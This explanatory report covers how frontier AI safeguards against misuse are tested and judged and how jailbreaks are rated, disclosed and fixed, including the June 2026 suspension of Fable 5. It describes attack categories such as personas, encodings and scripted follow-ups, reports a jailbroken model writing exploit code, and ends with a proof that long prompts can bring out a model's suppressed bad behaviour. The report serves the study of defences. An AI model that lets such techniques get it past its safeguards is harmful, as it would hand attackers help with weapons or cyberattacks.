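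The rule fits Fable 5's bounty less well, because hours of human work are not independent trials, but Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 allows a rough comparison. That challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak in roughly 3,700 hours. If universal jailbreaks turned up at that steady rate, 1,000 hours, the length of Fable 5's bounty, would pass without one about 76% of the time. A bounty of that length would therefore usually have missed the universal jailbreak in the 2025 system. The people who attacked Fable 5 may have been more skilled than the 2025 participants, which would make their 1,000 hours better evidence, but the number of hours doesn't measure skill.

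## Judging whether the safeguards are good enough

After a round of testing, someone has to decide whether the result is good enough for release. The result might be a universal jailbreak that took experts six hours to find, or a contest in which nobody found one. GovAI concludes in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that the field has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare across models, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. Possible standards range from allowing no jailbreaks to matching what competitors do, and developers often combine several.

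### No jailbreaks, or no universal ones

The strictest standard would allow a release only if nobody could jailbreak the model. It is simple and would be hard for a developer to argue around, but no leading model would meet it. In Gray Swan's public contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against even the most resistant model. The standard also treats a technique that unlocks a harmless borderline request as seriously as one that unlocks weapons advice. No developer has adopted it, though the US government came close to applying it in June 2026, when it restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic rated as minor.

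A looser standard requires only that nobody knows of a universal jailbreak. It focuses on the techniques that matter most, since a dangerous project usually requires answers to many questions. Anthropic used this standard to support the release of Fable 5, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* included the finding in its summary of the model's safeguards for corporate buyers.

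A developer can meet this standard by not looking very hard for jailbreaks. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that Anthropic's defences first achieved zero universal jailbreaks by January 2026. Yet *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published that month, reports that experts outside the bounty had found universal jailbreaks in one of the designs it tested.

OpenAI has used a standard that depends on fixing the jailbreaks found in testing. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 before their release, and OpenAI released both models after working on fixes. This approach rewards a company for giving skilled testers access, but the release decision then depends on how well the company retests its fixes.

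### A minimum cost or time to break

A decision-maker could instead require that a jailbreak take at least a certain amount of time or money to find. The UK AI Security Institute measures the time in expert hours, and FAR.AI estimates the cost in dollars. Anthropic relied partly on this idea when it released Fable 5.

Timm and colleagues break the cost into three parts:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

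They assume an attacker who screens combinations quickly, as FAR.AI did, and then tests those that pass on about 100 requests to check that they work reliably. They also raise the estimate when the successful combinations are minor variations of one idea, because an attacker is then less likely to find one.

On this calculation, the median cost across the five fields is $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. (FAR.AI's lower headline figures divide its total spending by the number of jailbreaks it found.) If the attacker skips the quick screening, the medians rise to $925 and about $3,300. FAR.AI rates anything under $500 as weak and $500 to $5,000 as moderate, so this less efficient attack moves both models from weak to moderate. The ranking of the four models stayed the same under every assumption the researchers tried. Cost is therefore a good way to compare models, but a minimum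 cost requirement means little unless it specifies what kind of attacker it assumes.

The effort also falls only on the person who finds the jailbreak. An expert may spend seven hours finding one that others can then copy from a forum in a minute.

### Added risk, and parity with competitors

Under another standard, a developer compares the world with the model to the world without it, and may release the model if the difference is small. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses this comparison and gives a low score when a jailbreak provides help already available from other tools. The comparison keeps a developer from blocking what anyone can find with a search engine.

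Judging a model only by the risk it adds has a drawback, because each release changes what is already available. Suppose every new model may add up to 10% to the existing risk. After ten releases, the risk could be 2.6 times its original level, even though every developer followed the rule. A limit on total risk would prevent this. Mowshowitz approves of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report for covering both the total risk and the part Anthropic's own models add.

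A model passes a parity test if its safeguards match those of other developers. A company can hardly call a defence impractical when its competitors already use it. But all the leading defences may be inadequate, and the result depends on which competitors are included. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies allow for rivals that take less care, whereas FAR.AI uses the strongest defences as its benchmark.

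### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published version 1.0 of its Minimal Standard in July 2026, alongside its comparison of four developers. It has these parts:

- Harms: the standard covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.
- Attacks: it covers 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something to it (such as a persona), 17 change its form (such as an encoding), and 6 are scripted follow-up messages.
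- Combinations: the model has to resist the techniques when an attacker combines them, as well as one at a time.
- Pass mark: no known or easily discovered version of these attacks "can reliably elicit operational compliance", which means specific help that an attacker could act on. In FAR.AI's tests, an attack is reliable if it works on at least 75% of the requests in any one field.
- Safeguards: the developer should use "reasonable, state-of-the-art" protections, of the kind that other companies have already deployed.
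- Exclusions: version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, other kinds of harm, and failures that do not involve misuse.
- Revision: FAR.AI plans to update the standard as attacks, defences and models change.

The pass mark is generous. FAR.AI's full test has 72 requests in each field, and a technique that works on 53 of them does not quite count as universal, even though it would get an attacker answers to most requests. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed, as did their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

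FAR.AI also suggests ways to meet the standard, though a company could pass without following all of them. It recommends monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, and adding separate filters that can read encoded text and take the earlier conversation into account. It also recommends training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing combinations of attacks.

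*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes every weakness FAR.AI found as fixable with existing defences, and suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of buying AI systems. However, the fixes may not be quick. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so a developer that has barely started could face a long delay.

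The standard is most useful for ruling out the release of models that fail it. Passing does not show that a model is secure, so the developer still has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Turning test results into an estimate of risk

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025) sets out five steps for making that argument. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve and which attackers and harms they must guard against. It then describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they work, and plans how to keep checking them after release. Finally, it explains why all this is sufficient.

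Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, follow these steps for an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer has to support five claims:

1. The model can add substantially to the risk in only one way, by helping novices along a particular route to harm.
2. The tests are more likely to overstate that risk than to understate it, including the risk a month ahead.
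3. The estimated risk is below a threshold that the developer set in advance.
4. If the risk starts rising towards the threshold, the developer will bring it down within a month.
5. The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is available.

The evidence starts with a set of harmful requests that represent the route to harm. Testers try to get the AI system to answer them, and the developer records how long each tester takes to get each number of answers. Bans would interrupt this work, so the developer lets the testers keep their accounts and adds to their recorded times the time that a banned attacker would lose. A separate group of testers measures that lost time by trying to open new accounts.

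The developer then uses these times to estimate a novice's chance of causing harm:

p₁( r/Q + e(r) ) = p₂( r/Q )

- r is the number of answers the novice has obtained.
- Q is the number of answers a day that the novice could use from a model without safeguards.
- e(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards to obtain r answers.
- p₂(t) is the chance of success after t days with an unprotected model, and p₁(t) is the chance with the protected one.

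Suppose a novice needs 300 answers from a model and can use ten a day. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success. If few people would persist that long, the safeguards may prevent most of the harm even if everyone could eventually get past them.

The added risk is

U = a · D · average of [ p₁(T) − p₀(T) ]

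where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, T is how long an attacker keeps trying, and p₀ is the chance of success without the model. Experts on the threat have to estimate most of these quantities. The safeguard tests supply only e(r), but without the rest of the calculation nobody could say whether 60 days of delay is a lot or a little.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if someone released a universal jailbreak while the model was in use. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to carry out a project. A developer that reacts within a month would be quick enough, though the one-month figure is arbitrary. They leave for future work harms that take only a few days or a few requests. This is a serious gap because some cyberattacks take hours.

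### Why repair speed belongs in the decision

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the response to a jailbreak. Suppose 200 people a year try to use a model for a serious attack. Each has a 2% chance of getting past the safeguards, and those who do are one percentage point more likely to cause the harm. The model then adds

200 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.04

events a year, or one every 25 years.

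Now suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak that works 90% of the time, and the developer takes two weeks to fix it. About 7.7 of the year's attempts fall in those two weeks, and they add 7.7 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.07 events, more than the other 50 weeks combined.

| Time until repair | Events added while the jailbreak works | Events added over the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| No such jailbreak | 0 | 0.04 |
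| 1 day | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 2 weeks | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 30 days | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 90 days | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Once the jailbreak has been public for about eight days, it adds more to the year's total than ordinary failures do over the rest of the year. If one such jailbreak appears each year, repairing it in one week instead of two cuts the total from 0.108 to 0.074. Halving the ordinary 2% failure rate cuts it only to 0.088. A developer that works only on the failure rate before release could be working on the smaller part of the problem.

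The example assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, but a public jailbreak would probably attract more people. It also assumes that two weeks is enough time to complete an attack. A two-week opening would help less with a project that takes months, although an attacker could collect hundreds of answers in that time and use them after the fix.

A release decision should consider how soon the developer would learn of a jailbreak, how fast it could fix the problem, and whether it would restrict the model if the fix failed. Response time should be measured from when attackers get the jailbreak, which may be well before anyone reports it. In 2025 Anthropic was paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. The hypothetical developer in the safety case also buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them, and updates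 its models every 24 hours to block the ones it finds. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers rehearse their response before release, which would show decision-makers how long a fix takes, so they wouldn't have to rely on the developer's promise.

### The misuse argument in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's Risk Report has many of the elements of a safety case, but it gives its conclusions in words instead of numbers. For each danger, Anthropic describes what its models can do and what protections it has, then rates the risk that remains. The core misuse argument covers chemical and biological weapons but leaves out cyberattacks, which Mowshowitz finds odd.

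Anthropic can no longer base this argument mainly on what its models cannot do. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with existing weapons. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for new ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Fable 5 is the same model, so the case for offering it to the public depends heavily on the safeguards.

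The contractor lapse undermined that case. The Next Web considers it the most serious disclosure in the report, more serious than the change in the misalignment rating that most of the press covered. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic went back and changed its February rating from "very low" to "low", and that these terms have no strict definition. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether eleven months without the classifiers should have moved the rating by one step, two steps or not at all.

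A formal safety case might not have caught the mistake. Clymer and colleagues support their claim that the safeguards will stay in place by citing the developer's procedures and the lack of outsiders likely to remove the safeguards. Neither point covers a developer that never switched the safeguards on for some of its traffic. A better case would include regular checks that every route to the model passes through the classifiers.

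### Guessed numbers, unusual testers and interested judges

Nobody knows how many people try to misuse a model each year, or how much the model helps them. If each of the three numbers used to calculate the 0.04 could be off by a factor of three, the true figure could be from one event in about 700 years to one a year. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

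Some conclusions hold despite this uncertainty. The eight-day figure depends only on how often attackers get past the safeguards with and without the jailbreak, because the number of attempts and the added chance of harm affect both cases equally. The model is therefore more useful for choosing between two improvements than for showing that the risk is below a threshold.

Testers also differ from real attackers in ways that can raise or lower the estimate. In the example safety case, testers have an easier job than a novice because they may attempt the requests in any order and learn how well each answer scored. But they cannot break the law to get new accounts, so experts have to guess how much that would help an attacker. The case also defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Its first claim would fail for a model like Mythos 5, which could also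 help well-resourced groups. The developer would need a separate argument about those groups, supported by tests from people at least as capable.

The developer usually decides what the test results mean. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies assess reported jailbreaks privately and have a reason to play down their severity. Confidentiality agreements may prevent researchers who disagree from saying so publicly. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models before release, so he has first-hand experience of this but also has an interest in how companies treat outside testers.

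Commercial pressure affects both testers and executives. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying testers a bonus for breaking the safeguards and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company, since a successful attack could delay a profitable release. No similar rule applies to the executives who make the final decision, although they usually own shares.

Writing the threshold down in advance is supposed to limit this pressure. Mowshowitz doubts that it will. If a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, he expects the company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants a much higher bar for changing them when a release is waiting. An outside review could at least show whether a company had cleared that bar. The trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested one for the August report but did not.

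## Responding to a jailbreak found after release

Once a model is public, far more people attack it than any developer could hire to test it, and some of them find jailbreaks that the testers missed. The developer must then decide how serious each jailbreak is and whether to restrict the model while it prepares a fix. In June 2026 the US government made the second decision for Anthropic, and the company's two newest models went offline for everyone.

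### From report to repair

A full response has seven steps, which resemble the ones software companies follow for security flaws:

1. Report: someone tells the developer what they did and what the model answered. This may be a researcher, a customer, another company or the developer's own monitoring staff.
2. Reproduce: staff run the technique many times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on each run. A technique that works one time in twenty will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, so a few failures don't disprove a report.
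3. Rate: staff judge how much harm the technique makes possible, partly by checking whether other tools already give the same help.
4. Contain: the developer limits the damage before it has a proper fix. It can make a classifier stricter, send a whole subject to a weaker model, close accounts or switch the model off. It can also search stored conversations for anyone who has already used the technique.
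5. Retrain: the developer generates variations of the attack and trains a classifier, or the model itself, to stop them.
6. Retest: testers try the original technique and new variations on the repaired system, and check how many harmless requests it now blocks.
7. Disclose: the developer tells whoever else needs to know, such as other developers, the government and eventually the public.

If attackers are already using a jailbreak, the developer may have to contain it before anyone has finished studying it. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak in active use against power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

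### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June, after testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. The order barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

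The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The firm describes the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

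The order cited national security authorities, but Anthropic said the letter did not explain the concern in detail. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence and had to work out which report officials were probably relying on.

That report came from researchers at Amazon. Anthropic first described their technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company said that evening that the model had identified a few minor vulnerabilities, all of them already known. In a fuller account on 30 June, it added that the model had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This made the finding more serious than the first statement suggested, because writing exploits was among the things Anthropic had tried to stop Fable 5 from doing.

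Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Eight models could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos-class models.

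The comparison is good evidence about the answers in the report, but weaker evidence about the method that produced them. The researchers showed some of what their method could get out of Fable 5, and someone else might have used it to get more. To rule that out, a developer has to try the method on tasks that weaker models cannot do. Anthropic says it reviewed the report and evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, and that the method only gave access to routine defensive work. But its announcement does not describe any tests on harder tasks.

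In response, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The fix therefore inconveniences programmers, although by Anthropic's own assessment the jailbreak gave attackers almost no help.

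On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Fable 5 had been public for three days before the order and was then offline for nearly three weeks.

Anthropic says that CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order, found both the old and the new safeguards very strong. If this is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led to the suspension. They may have formed that view only afterwards, and strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but their assessment makes the order look more like a precaution than a finding that the model was unsafe.

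### Arguments for and against the order

A defender of the order could start with Anthropic's own judgment in April that a model of this class was too dangerous to release without better safeguards. Within days of the release, officials had evidence that someone had bypassed the new safeguards, and they could not yet know how far the technique would go. A government can lift a suspension after two weeks, but it cannot take back an exploit that has reached a foreign intelligence service.

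Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not endorse the order, but they partly support the concern behind it. They argue that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk fields, and mention the Fable 5 case, although they call the jailbreak "alleged". They also think the pressure helped. Soon afterwards, Anthropic opened a much more transparent channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks, while its channel for biological and chemical weapons stayed closed. They attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the size of the risk.

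Others thought the order absurd, including Willison (2026), who introduced the news the next day with "Well this is nuts". Anthropic objected both to the decision and to how the government had made it. It said that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts.

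Export controls are hard to defend as a response, even for someone who shares the government's concern. An order against foreign nationals does not stop American criminals, and in practice this one cut off everyone, including the cybersecurity partners who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws. Those partners had vetted access to a model that was supposed to have fewer safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 gave them little they did not already have.

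The order also affected how customers abroad see American models. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says the order set off discussions about open source and AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use AI without depending on another country's permission. Foreign customers such as banks and hospitals had just seen that they could lose access to a model on a Friday evening, without warning and for reasons they could not examine.

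### Any jailbreak, or only a universal one

The government and Anthropic applied different rules. The government acted on a jailbreak that nobody had shown to be universal. Anthropic emphasised that no tester had yet found a universal one, and argued that the government's rule would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to every company. Anthropic is probably right, since every leading model has narrow jailbreaks.

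A rule based only on universal jailbreaks would also cause problems. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one for its models. If each such discovery led to a recall, every model would eventually be recalled, even if its developer could fix the problem within a day. And a narrow jailbreak can be worse than a broad one. For example, if a jailbreak only gets a model to find new flaws in the software that runs hospital equipment, few people would want to wait for a broader one before acting.

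Breadth is therefore a poor test on its own. A better test is to compare the harm that continued access might cause each day with what is lost each day offline, including the work defenders cannot do. At first nobody knows how much harm access might cause, so there is a reasonable case for a pause of a day or two while staff reproduce the jailbreak and try it on harder tasks. The case weakens as they learn that other models give the same help. Anthropic believed it had established this on the first evening. Officials had good reason to check for themselves, but it is less clear why that took until the end of the month.

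Intermediate measures were also possible. Fable 5 was already passing most biology questions to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic could have done the same with every security question while it investigated. Users could still have used Fable 5 for other work. The order did not allow this because it restricted who could use the models rather than what they could ask.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the difficulty in June was that Anthropic and the government had no common way to rate a jailbreak's severity. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes it as a scoring model to help companies and governments discuss the risks of a bypass.

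The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A jailbreak's rating depends on its scores on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
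| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

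Capability gain, the first axis, depends on how useful the answers are to someone who knows about hacking, while ease of weaponisation, the third, depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that gives an expert hacker valuable help, but only after days of careful prompting, would score high on the first axis and low on the third.

The score for capability gain also depends on the quality of the answers. If a jailbroken model lists fifty possible flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those two, so Anthropic would lower the score.

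With C, B, W and D for the scores on the four axes in the order of the table, the calculation is

initial level = CJS-0, if C = 0

initial level = band( C + B + W + D ), if C > 0

where "band" means looking up which level the total falls into. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is therefore CJS-0 even if it is public, effortless and works on everything.

Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each point triples it. A jailbreak with 4 points for capability gain and none elsewhere would have 3⁴ = 81 times the risk of one with no points, and so would a jailbreak with 1 point on each of the four axes. The two would start at the same level but pose very different problems. The first gives experts something dangerous, but it works on only one vulnerability and is hard to obtain, while the second is a minor problem on every axis.

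Anthropic lets raters raise the calculated level in such cases. They may do so if a single answer is severe enough, such as one revealing a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable. They may also raise it if the developer has no quick fix or if combining the jailbreak with others makes it worse. They may never lower it. This makes it harder for a company to understate a bad result, though it can still do so by choosing low scores at the start.

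The first of these exceptions also means that Anthropic's own scale does not follow the rule that only universal jailbreaks matter.

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the rating drops to CJS-0 once every scanner can find the flaw, because the scoring stops at the first axis.

A jailbreak's rating can go out of date in either direction. Capability gain falls as other tools improve, whereas discoverability can jump from zero to the maximum within hours if someone posts the technique online. A developer that rates a jailbreak only once could miss when it becomes urgent. A careless competitor can also lower the ratings of other developers' jailbreaks, because its model becomes one of the tools attackers already have.

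The Amazon technique would probably rate CJS-0 under this method, because weaker models could produce the same answers. Anthropic drafted the scale within weeks of the dispute, and the scale supports its side. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still reasonable, because a scale without that comparison would rate trivial findings as emergencies. Anthropic has invited its partners and the government to object to the details.

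Software security has had a similar scale for two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber draws lessons for AI from CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. CVSS scores mostly measure how bad a flaw could be, so security teams also use EPSS, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit it soon, and SSVC, which helps them decide, for example, whether to patch at once. Anthropic's scale combines severity with some of the factors that affect likelihood, but it is less developed as a guide to decisions. Anthropic has promised an immediate response to the most severe class. Even with an agreed rating, a government would still have to decide at what level to step in.

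### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system to CVSS and names three criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds, its scope, and how easy it is to deploy. These closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft.

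The more important difference may be who is behind it. Anthropic named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as its partners. *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum executive director's June testimony to a congressional subcommittee, lists those four companies as members of the forum, along with Meta and OpenAI. If all six used the same criteria, a researcher who found one jailbreak that worked on several models could expect similar ratings from their developers. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's comparison of four developers, is not on the list.

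The Forum also runs a system for members to share information about threats, which could help with jailbreaks that work on more than one company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it, since outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a warning to one company reaches the others.

A common scale would not have prevented the June dispute unless the government had also accepted it, and the government has been reluctant to say what standard it applies. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August but decided not to publish the text. Independent researchers therefore still cannot look up whether another narrow jailbreak would lead to another suspension.

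### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

A scale is of little use unless people who find jailbreaks can report them. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports of security flaws. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

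Most other channels are narrower, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave found when they compared them in August 2026.

| Developer | Where to report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open programme on HackerOne | No confidentiality agreement; publication after coordination; no payment |
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Bug bounty | Acceptance into the programme and a confidentiality agreement |
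| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bug bounty | Acceptance into the programme and a confidentiality agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | Jailbreaks excluded from its vulnerability programme |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | Jailbreaks excluded from its bounty programme |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Jailbreaks excluded from its vulnerability programme |

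Barton-Cooper wrote to the SpaceXAI address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's reporting route. A user can mark an answer as unsafe with a thumbs-down, but the form has no field for describing the technique and no way to track the report. Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. They disagree, and say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic had a new classifier ready in under three weeks, which supports their view for a single technique. Google's argument is stronger for weaknesses in the model's own training, but the time needed to fix them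 doesn't justify refusing reports.

Companies may also avoid reports because of liability. Legal scholars have warned since 2024 that a developer that documents a risk creates a record that people could later use to sue it for negligence, and a report that nobody acknowledges leaves less of a record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer this as a possible explanation for the silence, but have no direct evidence that it explains any particular case. They do show that companies care about liability. In April 2026, OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI, then withdrew its support after a public backlash.

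The bounties for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons pay researchers but restrict what they may disclose. Anthropic forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's terms state that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." It is unclear whether a researcher bound by such terms may warn a second company that the same technique works on its model. The developers also grade submissions against criteria that participants cannot see.

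Some secrecy is necessary. A software company can publish the details of a flaw after most customers have installed the update, but a jailbreak that one developer has fixed may still work on another developer's model, or work again with slight changes. Publishing a full prompt for extracting weapons advice could be dangerous for years. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree and would keep prompts and harmful answers confidential. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed, and to inform governments and other affected developers.

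The paper's strongest practical argument against requiring an NDA is that it keeps some researchers away. A researcher who refuses to sign can publish the jailbreak on social media, sell it or keep quiet, and none of these helps the developer fix it. The paper quotes one user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". Meanwhile, some people with worse intentions are learning the same skills. The paper cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can get help with weapons and plan attacks.

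### Pliny the Liberator's withheld jailbreak

In July 2026 a jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator announced a universal jailbreak but withheld the method. Withholding it was safer for the public, because attackers could have copied a working technique before any developer fixed it. But outsiders had to rely on Pliny's account, and could not check how many kinds of request the technique covered, whether the answers it produced were accurate, or whether it met anyone else's definition of universal.

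FAR.AI reported on 29 July, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that it had found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak evidence against Pliny's claim, because FAR.AI's attacks did not adapt to the models' replies.

If the technique existed and targeted cyber safeguards, it would score high for breadth on Anthropic's scale and low for discoverability, at least until someone published it or found it independently. Its score for capability gain would depend on answers that nobody else has seen. Without the method or a developer's confirmation, the claim remains unverified. A developer could have reproduced and fixed the jailbreak under a confidentiality agreement, or the jailbreak may never have existed.

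### A clearing house for jailbreaks

An independent body could test claims like Pliny's without publishing the technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house that would accept reports all year, grade them against a standard that all the leading developers helped write, and tell every affected company at once. Participating developers would fund the rewards. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks people found in each model, how severe they were and how long the repairs took. The repair times would let outsiders check a developer's promise to act quickly.

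The CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988, is the precedent for handling jailbreaks found after release. It brings together the companies affected by a flaw and keeps the details private for a limited time. It then publishes an advisory, so no single company can keep the flaw secret. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. Developers do not have to respond to these reports.

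A clearing house would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which criminals and intelligence services would want to steal. It would also need specialists who could judge whether an answer about a pathogen or a nerve agent was correct, and few people can do that.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the clearing house notify the relevant government bodies and the developers at the same time. Since June, developers have had reason to fear that such a notice could lead to their model being taken offline before they have time to reproduce the jailbreak. Governments could ease that fear by stating in advance how severe a confirmed jailbreak must be before they intervene, and how much time the developer would get to fix it first.

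## Why complete prevention may be impossible

Anthropic has said that it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. Several research groups have tried to prove such claims mathematically. Each proof depends on assumptions about the model, the safeguard and the attacker, and these determine how well it applies to a real product.

### Drawing out rare behaviour with a long prompt

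Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text. P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities the bad and good components give to that text, and α is the bad component's share. The components might come from different kinds of training text, such as abusive forums and polite letters. Safety training makes α small.

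A prompt changes the balance. After the model has read a prompt s, the odds that it continues as the bad component are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

An attacker therefore wants a prompt that the bad component is much more likely to produce than the good component is. Suppose α, the bad component's initial weight, is one in a billion, and each sentence of the prompt is a thousand times more likely under the bad component. After three sentences the odds are about even, and after four they are a thousand to one in favor of the bad component.

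The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists with a length, in sentences, of

(1/β) · ( ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 )

Here β measures how much each sentence separates the two components, and ε is the remaining gap between the model's behaviour and the bad component's. Because α appears inside a logarithm, extra safety training only slightly increases the length of the prompt an attacker needs. In the example, if the bad component is made a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs one more sentence.

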